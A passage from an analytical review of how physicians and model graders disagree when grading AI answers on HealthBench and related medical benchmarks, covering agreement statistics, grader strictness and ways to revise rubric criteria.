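The quality of the answer seemed to matter more. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by how often physicians said "met". Disagreement followed an inverted U, with physicians agreeing about clearly good and clearly bad answers and splitting over those in between. This pattern is partly automatic, because the same verdicts define both quality and disagreement. Two graders must have agreed if their pass rate is 100% and disagreed if it is 50%. Leaving each item out of its own quality score reduced the variance explained from 8.3% to 3.0%.

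The evidence is also weaker for the low-quality end of the U than for the high-quality end. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of items in the highest quality group and 38.5% in the lowest, but the lowest group includes everything with a pass rate under 50%, so it probably mixes clearly bad answers with doubtful ones.

Finally, the researchers tried to predict from the text which items would split physicians. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen split item as more likely to split physicians than a randomly chosen unanimous one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Simple features such as word counts and wording scored 0.58. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored about 0.49. Borgohain and Mariathas note that other researchers reached 0.78 when predicting expert disagreement about diabetic eye disease, where a hard-to-read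 image may be a clearer sign that experts will disagree.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty, which HealthBench calls reducible and irreducible. Uncertainty is reducible if a follow-up question could supply the missing information, as when a user asks about a drug without mentioning a pregnancy. If researchers haven't established which of two treatments works better, no follow-up question will help, and the uncertainty is irreducible. Physicians had labelled conversations by kind of uncertainty in a separate process, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement on 8,526 items from 711 labelled conversations.

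| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Only medical knowledge uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Information missing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Physicians split on 28% of items where information was missing and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of a split (the share of items that split divided by the share that didn't) were 2.55 times as high where information was missing. In a separate set of labels, physicians also split more often when a conversation gave too little context (35.3% of items) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

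The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, which may explain why unsettled medicine didn't divide them. It can be easy to see whether an answer mentions that the evidence is mixed, so physicians who would treat the patient differently could still give the same verdict. The 13.4% is therefore poor evidence that physicians agree about unsettled medical questions or would endorse the same criteria for them.

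The labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better written. They are probably right, but the 3% figure understates how much disagreement could be removed. If physicians had disagreed on the items with missing information only as often as on those with no uncertainty, disagreement across all 8,526 items would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%, a drop of nearly a third.

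This assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits, which is uncertain. Conversations with gaps may also have attracted different criteria, such as whether the answer asks for the missing details, and those might be harder to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report comparing the groups on the same criterion. The labels explain about as much of the disagreement here as the criterion does in the full dataset, so the two results could partly be the same effect. A better test would add the missing facts to some conversations and have physicians grade answers to both versions against the same criteria.

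### When the criterion and the answer are both clear

Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that much of the remaining disagreement comes from particular combinations of answer and criterion. An invented example shows how this can happen. A parent asks what to do about a small child who has been vomiting since lunch. The rubric has two criteria, "Recommends oral rehydration solution" and "Tells the parent when to seek emergency care", and two models answer:

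- Answer 1: "Give him small sips of oral rehydration solution. If he becomes hard to wake, don't wait until morning."
- Answer 2: "Give him small sips of a drink with some salt and sugar in it. If he becomes hard to wake, take him to the emergency department."

Any physician would understand both criteria and both answers, but they could still grade them differently. One might mark the first answer "met" on emergency care because they take "don't wait until morning" to mean going to hospital that night. Another might mark it "not met" because the parent could ring an advice line instead. The second answer is explicit about the emergency department, but physicians could disagree about whether a drink with salt and sugar counts as oral rehydration solution, since a parent might mix it wrongly or buy a sports drink.

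| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends oral rehydration solution | Agree: met | Split |
| Tells the parent when to seek emergency care | Split | Agree: met |

Each criterion splits physicians on one of the two answers, and each answer splits them on one of the two criteria. This means that neither the criterion nor the answer alone helps predict where physicians will disagree, although the two together predict it perfectly. A variance decomposition that included only the criterion would leave all of this disagreement in the residual. Embeddings would probably not capture it either, because they mostly represent a text's topic, and all four combinations are about a vomiting child.

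*ClinConsensus* attributes its lowest agreement to implicit details, which fit this pattern because they were often emergency thresholds, limits on medication, or follow-up plans.

Physicians may also give different ratings because they think both verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish this from lasting differences in interpretation and lapses of attention. Suppose all physicians think that "don't wait until morning" could go either way. If the form makes them choose, half might pick "met" and half "not met", the same split that would appear if each half thought the other wrong. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every option they consider reasonable, which would distinguish the two situations.

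### Why unexplained disagreement may still be reducible

A low share of variance explained is weak evidence that disagreement can't be reduced. Suppose two physicians have a 5% chance of disagreeing on each item in one half of a set and a 40% chance on each item in the other half. Knowing which half an item belonged to would explain only about 18% of the variance in disagreement, because the rest would depend on which two physicians happened to grade it. But if organisers could fix whatever was wrong with the second half, overall disagreement would fall from 22.5% to 5%.

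The features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested were also fairly crude. The uncertainty labels describe a whole conversation, although missing information might matter for only some of the criteria. The researchers recognise this and propose that physicians flag the combinations of answer and criterion that lack information. They also studied only 34 criteria, which physicians had already vetted for wide use. That vetting might have excluded criteria that divided physicians badly, so the small share of disagreement attributed to the criterion may not hold for the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of HealthBench. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, which had a wider range of criteria, physicians agreed much more about calculations than about applying evidence to a patient.

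Changing how physicians grade can also change how much they agree. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to real patients' questions, either as a whole or one sentence at a time. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes raters choose each option equally often by chance. Rating single sentences raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because judging a sentence isn't quite the same task as judging an answer, but they still suggest that the level of agreement isn't fixed.

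Borgohain and Mariathas support their conclusion by comparing HealthBench with diagnosis, where doctors also disagree a great deal. Pathologists reading breast biopsies matched a reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time. Psychiatric field trials found a kappa of 0.28 for agreement on major depression despite structured criteria, and radiologists in clinical trials disagree on roughly 30% to 40% of cases. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of emergency cases, physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

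These figures are close to HealthBench's 77.5% agreement but aren't directly comparable with it. The pathologists chose among four diagnoses, so they would have matched less often by chance, and their answers were compared with the consensus of three experts rather than with one colleague's answer. The organisers also deliberately included many borderline biopsies. Even comparable figures wouldn't show that the disagreement is unavoidable, because pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the consensus 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

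Borgohain and Mariathas mistakenly compare their 2.4% for physicians with another evaluation's intraclass correlation of 0.43, which they describe as substantially higher. The 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from the raters, so a lower number is better, whereas an intraclass correlation rises when raters agree more. HealthBench's kappa of about 0.36 is more comparable to the 0.43.

### Grading the same item twice

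*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the variation in ratings into four parts: real differences between the items rated, general differences between raters, a rater's particular reaction to an item, and random inconsistency. A study can't separate the last two if each rater sees each item only once, as in HealthBench. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports the same problem in its own design, which had one rating per combination of conditions.

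Having physicians judge the same cases twice can separate their lasting views from momentary inconsistency. In an experiment that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 49 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies, then read the same slides again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
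| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

On atypia, pathologists disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time and with each other 57% of the time. If everyone had shared the same standards but remained just as inconsistent, they would still have disagreed on about 47% of readings. Lasting differences of opinion therefore account for only about a fifth of the disagreement. The same calculation gives about a quarter to a third for the other three diagnoses. (Nine months is long enough for a pathologist's standards to shift, so some of the "inconsistency" may be a real change of mind.)

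Surgeons can also disagree with their own earlier answers. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the responses changed.

The closest evidence for AI answers comes from Bologna and colleagues, whose six physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study. After the researchers reduced the ratings to three grades, the physicians repeated their earlier rating 97.2% of the time for correctness and 86.1% for relevance, but only 47.2% (17 of 36 comparisons) for whether an answer communicated risks. Different physicians also agreed with each other least on risks. With so few answers, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between correctness and risks is large enough to take seriously. Judging whether an answer explains the risks requires noticing what it leaves out, as do many HealthBench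 criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas guess from the atypia result that momentary inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of their residual. Having physicians grade the same items twice would measure this share. If HealthBench's physicians reversed 5% of their own verdicts, inconsistency would account for about 22% of their disagreement, and most of the rest would be lasting differences in how they read the item. If they reversed 18%, the share would be about 80%.

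The two results would require different remedies. Averaging several verdicts works well against inconsistency, and giving graders more time per item might too. If the differences are lasting, organisers would learn more by asking physicians on each side to explain their verdicts.

A test of how often physicians reverse their own verdicts need not be large. If they reverse about 10%, regrading 300 items would estimate the rate to within roughly 3.4 percentage points, provided the reversals are independent. Organisers should draw the items at random. Items on which physicians split are more likely to include a careless verdict, so regrading only those would make physicians look less consistent than they are. Organisers should also wait long enough for physicians to forget their first verdicts.

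After physicians choose a verdict in the second round, the form could let them mark both verdicts as reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues propose. A physician who switches from "met" to "not met" but considers both defensible hasn't necessarily been careless. If many reversals are of this kind, the grading form requires physicians to make a choice that they don't think the item supports.

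## Comparing a model grader with physicians

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly better than physicians agree with each other. It can do this and still make mistakes, because two physicians who both make mistakes agree with each other less often than either would with a flawless grader. The result also depends on whose verdicts researchers use as the reference. In the Japanese data, all nine model graders beat the physicians in one comparison and none do in another.

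### What makes a comparison fair

The model and the physicians should grade the same items, and researchers should compute the same statistic for both. In *LiveMedBench*, for example, two physicians and the model grader rate the same 50 randomly chosen cases, and macro-F1 measures agreement in every comparison.

The model and the physicians should also be judged against the same kind of reference. If a study compares each physician with one colleague, it should compare the model with one physician at a time. Comparing the model with a panel's combined verdict would give it an advantage.

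HealthBench's comparison meets all three conditions. Borgohain and Mariathas give GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians as 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on their sample of 3,000 graded examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. Each of these two figures could be off by about 0.02, so the model's lead is small. The repeat reused HealthBench's physician verdicts, so it confirms the calculation but adds no new physicians. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a higher F1 of 0.79 for GPT-4.1, but the repeat supports the lower figure.

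Borgohain and Mariathas suggest testing how well model graders do on the items that divide physicians. Two physicians per item aren't enough for that. If one says "met" and the other "not met", any grader matches exactly one of them. A grader could reach at most about 89% agreement on HealthBench, by matching every unanimous verdict and one of the two verdicts on every other item.

### What a perfect grader would score

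Suppose that every item has one right verdict and that each physician gives it with probability $a$. Suppose also that physicians make their mistakes independently, and equally often on items that deserve "met" and items that don't. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so HealthBench's 77.5% agreement gives

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.775, \qquad a \approx 0.87$$

A perfect grader would match a physician whenever the physician was right, or about 87% of the time. Calculating its macro-F1 also requires the share of items that deserve "met". Physicians marked 77.0% of items "met", which is what we would expect if 86.4% of items deserved it and physicians were wrong about 13% of the time.

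| HealthBench, % of items (calculated) | Physician: met | Physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect grader: met** | 75.2 | 11.2 | 86.4 |
| **Perfect grader: not met** | 1.8 | 11.8 | 13.6 |

A perfect grader would have F1 scores of 0.92 for "met" and 0.65 for "not met", which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.78. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is 0.71, only about a quarter of the way from the physicians' 0.68 to that maximum. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.1 gives the right verdict about 91% of the time, compared with 87% for a typical physician.

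Disagreement among physicians caps the achievable F1, but if these assumptions are roughly right, GPT-4.1's 0.709 is well below that cap. Borgohain and Mariathas instead say the score probably reflects the cap rather than a limitation of the model.

The assumptions could be wrong, though. The table implies that nearly half of the physicians' "not met" verdicts are mistakes (11.2 of 23.0), which seems high. Physicians may also share errors, for instance if a fluent answer leads them all to miss the same omission. If every physician misjudged the same 5% of items, they could still agree on 77.5% of items overall, but a perfect grader would match each of them only 82% of the time. A grader that made only those same errors would look better than the perfect grader because it would match each physician 87% of the time.

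The calculation also fails if some items have no single right verdict. HealthBench's disagreement rate could also arise if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of items and unanimous on the rest. Any verdict on a divided item would match half of the physicians, so no grader could agree with individual physicians more than 77.5% of the time, which is how often physicians agree with each other.

Even then, a grader could beat the physicians' macro-F1 without being more accurate than a physician. "Not met" is the rarer verdict, but macro-F1 weights both verdicts equally, so a grader can raise its score by choosing "not met" more often on the divided items. If it marked about 64% of those items "not met", it would score roughly 0.71. We can't tell from GPT-4.1's macro-F1 whether it is more accurate than physicians or just stricter on items that could go either way. If its raw agreement with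 physicians were clearly above 77.5%, strictness alone could not explain its score.

### How the reference changes the result in JHealthBench-L

Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader configurations on 997 items against an adjudicated reference, in which physicians and other authors had settled the disagreements between the two original graders. The score columns in the table show the score for a whole answer.

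| Grader | Macro-F1 | Average difference in score | Average score relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | 0.197 | −0.130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 0.184 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | 0.180 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.226 | −0.192 |
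| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 0.820 | 0.189 | −0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low reasoning | 0.820 | 0.216 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 | −0.219 |
| Two physicians, with each other | 0.756 | 0.235 | – |

All nine configurations score above 0.756, but the last row compares each physician with one fallible colleague. The other rows compare a model with verdicts from which adjudicators had removed many individual errors. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that this difference helps explain the result.

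No model scored as high against the adjudicated reference as either physician (0.858 and 0.898), but the reference was based partly on the physicians' own verdicts. When the physicians agreed, the reference normally kept their verdict, so both matched it. When they disagreed, only one did. They agreed 75.6% of the time, so their average agreement with the reference should be 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or 87.8%, which is the average of their two scores. This average would have been the same if the adjudicators had settled every disagreement at random, so it does not measure the physicians' accuracy.

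A fairer comparison would use a physician who had no part in building the reference. Nobody ran that test, but the perfect-grader assumptions allow an estimate. Under them, 75.6% agreement implies that each physician is right about 86% of the time. If the adjudicators always chose the right verdict when the two physicians disagreed, an outside physician of the same accuracy would score about 0.84. Four of the nine configurations scored slightly higher than that, and the rest scored lower. The best one has a 95% interval of 0.826 to 0.874, which includes 0.84, so the safest conclusion is that the better model graders were about as accurate as one physician.

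Hisada and colleagues also compared graders with individual physicians, using HealthBench's original English verdicts on 52 of the conversations they had adapted. The model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, lower than the 0.728 physicians scored against each other. The result for HealthBench as a whole was the opposite. The gap could be partly chance because the sample is so small, and the graders and the mix of conversations also differed between the two comparisons. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that every model grader matches physicians on every part of HealthBench.

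A model's general ability seems to be a poor predictor of how well it grades. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote better answers than Qwen3.8-27B on the Japanese benchmark (0.574 versus 0.488) but was the worst of the nine graders. Letting Qwen3.8-27B reason before each verdict lowered its macro-F1.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* provides the best-matched comparison. It compares the model grader with the majority verdict of three physicians, and each physician with their colleagues' combined verdict, which also amounts to a majority of three. No physician's own verdict counts towards the reference they are compared with. The model scored 0.930 and the physicians averaged 0.904.

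The model's lead was largest on recommendations (0.873 versus 0.809) and on applying evidence to the patient (0.848 versus 0.801), the criteria on which physicians disagreed most. Physicians did better at detecting critical errors (0.930 versus 0.906), although the model's interval (0.825 to 0.970) includes their score. All the answers came from one model and concerned laboratory reports, so the result may not apply to conversations like HealthBench's.

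### Comparisons without adjudication

*ClinConsensus* compares three model graders with each of its two groups of physicians separately. The last row gives the physicians' average across the 11 models that wrote the answers, so it is calculated slightly differently from the graders' rows.

| Macro-F1 | Against group 1 | Against group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
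| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| The other group of physicians | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

GPT-5.1 and the untrained Qwen3-8B did about as well as physicians. The trained grader did clearly better, scoring a little over halfway between their level and the roughly 0.87 that a perfect grader would score under the earlier assumptions. It can beat the physicians whose verdicts it learned from because their individual mistakes partly cancel out over 52,209 training examples.

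But the trained grader may do less well on new cases. The researchers trained it on answers from 12 models and tested it on answers from 11 others. The physicians graded answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases, and those models match the 23 used for training and testing. The grader had therefore probably seen the test criteria, and the physicians' verdicts on them, during training. A harder test would use cases left out of training.

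Model graders did worse in a study in Rwanda. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians and five models rate about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. The raters scored answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, such as whether the answer fits the local context. Kappa averaged 0.32 between two clinicians, 0.53 between two models, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician.

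A model more accurate than the clinicians should have agreed with them more than they agreed with each other, as long as errors were independent. These models agreed with them less, so the models were either less accurate than the clinicians or applying a different standard. The high agreement between models doesn't show which, because models can agree on a mistake as easily as on a correct view.

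Williams and colleagues also tested whether each model's average score on a criterion was practically equivalent to the clinicians' average, meaning within 0.2 points. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria, and the best weighted combination of models was equivalent on five. Equivalent averages are limited evidence of agreement, because a model could have the same average as the clinicians while giving low scores to different answers.

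Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubric may be one reason their results are so much worse than HealthBench's. A HealthBench grader answers yes or no to a specific criterion, whereas a grader giving a general five-point rating has to rely much more on judgment. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The gap between the models' scores and the clinicians' also varied with language. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, the gap grew by 0.24 points for Google's MedGemma and 0.12 for GPT-5, but shrank by 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Testing a grader in English is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another language.

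### Strictness

Models and physicians disagree partly because they differ in how readily they mark a criterion "met". In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria "met", compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. This difference means that GPT-5.1 would have disagreed with the first group on at least 14% of items and with the second on at least 17%, even if it had ranked the answers exactly as they did.

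All nine configurations in the Japanese test also gave lower scores than the reference, by an average of 0.05 to 0.22. The largest shift is about two thirds of the difference between the best and worst scores among the 18 models on that benchmark. In MedRealMM, a panel of physicians gave Claude Opus 4.7's answers an average score of 59.5%, while three model graders gave the same answers 49.3% to 52.7%.

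A recent OpenAI model was the strictest grader in each of three studies that tested several: GPT-5 in the Rwandan study and MedRealMM, and GPT-6.1-Sol in the Japanese study. Replacing GPT-4.1 with one of these models as the HealthBench grader would probably lower scores, even for identical answers.

A grader that says "met" less often gives lower scores on criteria with positive points but higher scores on those with negative points, where "met" means a deduction. Reporting agreement separately for the two kinds is therefore useful, as Zhou and colleagues do for MedRealMM. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians less on positive criteria (an AC1 of 0.768) than on negative ones (0.920), and the other two graders showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues conclude that physicians are more willing to award positive criteria. That fits the physicians' higher scores, but part of the gap may arise because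 AC1 rises when nearly all verdicts are the same. Most verdicts on negative criteria are probably "not met", since a good model commits few of the faults those criteria describe.

If a grader is equally strict with every model, the ranking stays the same. *ClinConsensus* compared the rankings that GPT-5.1 and the trained grader produced on the full benchmark. Both put GPT-5.2 first, and they agreed on four of the top five models but only two of the top three. The rank correlation was 0.79, so changing the grader kept the broad order of the models but often reordered models with similar scores.

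Graders can also favour particular kinds of answer. In Rwanda, the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length, by a factor of 1.2 for clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers that other clinicians had written. The largest equivalent figure for a model rating answers from its own family was 1.66.

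MedRealMM found that physicians' replies to real patients outscored every model's. Zhou and colleagues checked their graders only on answers from Claude Opus 4.7, so they can't rule out that the graders scored physicians' replies more strictly or more leniently than models' replies.

The measured strictness of a grader can also depend on the sample. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four graders with physicians' verdicts in two audits for *NPCBench*, a benchmark for a cancer of the upper throat. One audit had 548 verdicts, and the other had 1,013 verdicts from 54 answers to six cases.

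| Grader | Agreement, first audit | Kappa | Agreement, second audit | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4% | 0.610 | 70.5% | 0.387 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.4% | 0.578 | 77.8% | 0.544 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 0.553 | 77.6% | 0.547 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.2% | 0.472 | 76.9% | 0.538 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the benchmark's main grader, was the best of the four in the first audit and the worst in the second. In the second, it agreed with physicians on only 51.8% of the criteria they had marked "met", but on 85.8% of those they had marked "not met". These rates imply that physicians marked about 45% of the criteria "met" and the model about 31%. The first audit alone would not have revealed this problem, but the second is not conclusive either because it covered only six cases.

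### Repeatability

Model graders are more consistent with themselves than physicians are with each other. When Qwen3.8-27B graded the Japanese items three times, any two runs gave the same verdict on 92% to 94% of them. In Rwanda, kappa between repeated runs of the same model averaged 0.90.

Some noise remains. When Hisada and colleagues regraded identical answers against 183 unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed, or about one in a rubric of 13 criteria. They needed this figure to tell whether adapting the criteria to Japan had made a difference. For criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts changed, so the new wording probably caused most of those changes.

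Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict can remove some of this noise, but it won't correct a consistent tendency. Qwen3.8-27B's macro-F1 stayed between 0.845 and 0.852 across three runs, which means it disagreed with the reference on about 15% of items each time. Most of those disagreements must have recurred, because the runs differed from each other on only 6% to 8% of items.

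### The same verdict for different reasons

A model and a physician can also give the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues had three models judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete, then compared the models' explanations with clinicians' notes on what was missing. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noted that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's explanation cited missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

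When a model marked an answer incomplete and clinicians did not, it had usually flagged a gap that they considered unimportant (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the setup). Among the incomplete answers that a model passed, it had missed the omission altogether in 49% to 77%.

The models were generally poor at this task. On 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, the best model had a 56% chance of scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one, where guessing would give 50%. The best result on HealthBench conversations was 66%, but there DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade HealthBench's ideal answers against the physicians' criteria and treated its grades as the clinicians' verdict. When the other models graded with the same criteria, their success rate rose to between 85% and 93%. DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded this result as circular, because it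 mostly measures agreement with GPT-4.1.

Judging completeness without a list is harder than applying a rubric, so the 24.6% probably overstates the problem for narrow criteria. A grader has only one reason to mark "Mentions fluid resuscitation" as not met. But the same problem can occur with a criterion that forbids any factual error, since a physician might fail an answer for a wrong dose and the model might fail it for a harmless detail elsewhere. Their verdicts would match on that answer but differ on one where the dose was the only error. HealthBench's instructions already require the model to explain each verdict, so researchers could check for this by asking physicians for their reasons too.

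One criterion in the Rwandan study was whether an answer might be biased against a demographic group. Clinicians saw such bias in some answers but disagreed about which ones. Nearly all the models gave every answer a perfect score, so they agreed with each other almost completely. None of the combinations of models that Williams and colleagues tried matched the clinicians' scores closely enough to pass.

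## Keeping, rewriting or dropping a criterion

Whether to keep, rewrite or drop a criterion depends on whether physicians endorse it and whether they agree on which answers meet it. Few physicians would object to checking answers for demographic bias, but the clinicians in Rwanda disagreed about which answers showed it, so that criterion needs clearer wording. HealthBench's sertraline criterion rewards answers that suggest skipping a dose. Any physician can tell whether an answer does this, but some consider the advice dangerous, and clearer wording would only make graders reward it more consistently.

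| | Physicians give the same verdicts | Physicians give different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians endorse the criterion** | Keep it | Clarify the wording or the conversation, then grade again |
| **Physicians dispute the criterion** | Adjudicate the medicine and the points | Adjudicate the medicine, then rewrite; drop the criterion if the dispute remains |

### Sorting criteria into the four cases

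One objection should be enough to treat a criterion as disputed until someone has read the objection. Requiring two objections would have missed at least 62 of the 65 criteria that the Japanese reviewers flagged. Many objections will be matters of taste, which an adjudicator can dismiss quickly.

Grading agreement is harder to establish for a single criterion, but a rough screen is feasible. Two physicians could grade five answers of varying quality, and organisers could set aside any criterion on which they disagree for two or more answers. If physicians disagree on 40% of answers for an unclear criterion and 10% for a clear one, this rule catches about 66% of the unclear criteria and wrongly sets aside about 8% of the clear ones. A rubric of 11 criteria would need 110 verdicts.

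When a criterion has both problems, the medical one should be settled first, because the answer may change what graders have to look for. Verdicts on the old wording can't be carried over to the new wording. Hisada and colleagues had a model grade the same answers against the translated and final criteria. For criteria that physicians had modified during review or adjudication, 28.3% of the verdicts changed.

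Dropping a criterion makes sense if it duplicates another, or if physicians still disagree about the medicine after looking at the evidence. If they still disagree, organisers could instead reward answers that say the evidence is mixed, since HealthBench's physicians graded conversations about unsettled medicine as consistently as any others. The Japanese project's team removed only 18 of 1,030 criteria and changed the points on 14.

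### Working through the sertraline criterion

Physicians dispute the original criterion, which is worth 7 points, but they should grade most answers alike. The next step is therefore to have an adjudicator settle the medical disagreement. The adjudicator might notice that the criterion rewards advice to split a dose as well as advice to skip one. A physician could accept taking half the dose in the morning and half in the evening, but object to missing a day. The Japanese adjudicators decided to deduct 10 points.

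Suppose physicians endorse that version, then grade five answers with it and disagree about two that mention dividing the dose but refer the user to her psychiatrist. The criterion then needs clarifying, and organisers could reword it as "Advises splitting or skipping doses without first telling the user to ask her psychiatrist," which those two answers clearly do not do.

The last step is to reread the whole rubric. The reworded criterion nearly duplicates the 10-point penalty already in HealthBench's rubric. If both stayed, an answer would lose 20 points for one mistake, so organisers should drop one.

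### Remedies for inconsistent grading

A common recommendation is to replace broad ratings with narrow yes-or-no questions. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study of this approach, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers started with rating scales for AI answers to questions about metabolic health, including diabetes, and broke them into a much larger set of yes-or-no criteria. Raters agreed with each other significantly more when they used the yes-or-no criteria, as measured by the intraclass correlation.

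Human raters took too long to apply the full list of criteria, so three medical experts voted on which ones were relevant to each answer. Using only those criteria cut evaluation time by more than half, making it faster than the rating scales, and agreement stayed high. When Google's Gemini model did the filtering instead, its decisions matched the experts' majority vote only 77% of the time, but the gain in agreement was equivalent to that from the experts' filtering.

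The researchers also tested whether the criteria could detect worse answers. For each of 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, a model answered health questions with the person's full data and again without key test results. An automated grader consistently gave the second set lower scores on the yes-or-no criteria, but the difference was smaller and less reliable on the rating scales.

This study is good evidence against broad rating scales, but HealthBench's criteria are already yes-or-no, and physicians still disagree on 22.5% of items. The study didn't compare vague yes-or-no criteria with precise ones. Some of the gain may also come from asking more questions, because a total over many answers varies less than a single rating, even if each answer is no more reliable.

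Precise wording can also make a criterion less acceptable to physicians. In the Japanese chest-pain conversation, one criterion gives 9 points for telling the user to call 119. Hisada and colleagues found that 48 of 54 answers met it. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but didn't give the number. Anyone can check whether an answer contains "119", so graders should agree, but a physician could reasonably think that "call an ambulance" should earn the points too. Organisers should therefore ask physicians again whether they endorse a criterion after narrowing it.

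Example answers can clarify a criterion without narrowing it as much. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a scoping review, recommends defining each score level with representative answers. For a yes-or-no criterion, that could mean one answer that just meets it and one that just fails. Examples should work best when physicians consistently read a criterion differently.

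If physicians may be disagreeing because the conversation lacks information, organisers can add it. This takes more work than rewording a criterion, because every model has to answer the new conversation. If the conversation is meant to test whether the model asks for the missing fact, adding it would defeat the purpose, so the criterion could instead name the question that a good answer should include.

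Adding graders reduces the effect of careless or idiosyncratic verdicts. If each physician is right 87% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 95% of the time and a majority of five about 98%. But extra graders can't settle an item on which physicians are evenly split. They also don't make the criterion any clearer, so organisers have to pay for them again with every new set of answers.

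Adjudication takes less work if organisers reserve it for the largest disagreements. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 answers on a 24-point scale and differed on 125. A third expert decided only the 18 with the largest gaps, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the rest. Organisers using a rubric could start with disputed verdicts on criteria worth 8 to 10 points. An adjudicator's decision doesn't show that other physicians would agree, so a physician who wasn't involved should check any criterion rewritten on that basis.

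Organisers can also let the score reflect the spread of opinion. If 60% of physicians say an answer meets a 10-point criterion, the answer can earn 6 points. This is reasonable when both verdicts are defensible, but it works badly for disputes about medicine. If half the physicians would award 7 points for advice to skip a dose and half would deduct 10, the average is −1.5, so the advice would score as almost neutral even though neither group thinks it is.

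### What keeping only agreed criteria costs

A simpler policy is to keep only criteria that several physicians have validated, as OpenAI does in HealthBench Consensus. In 2025, OpenAI published a chart comparing scores on this subset with scores on the full benchmark.

| Model | Full HealthBench (%) | HealthBench Consensus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 91.1 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 91.5 |
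| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 82.6 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 90.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 |

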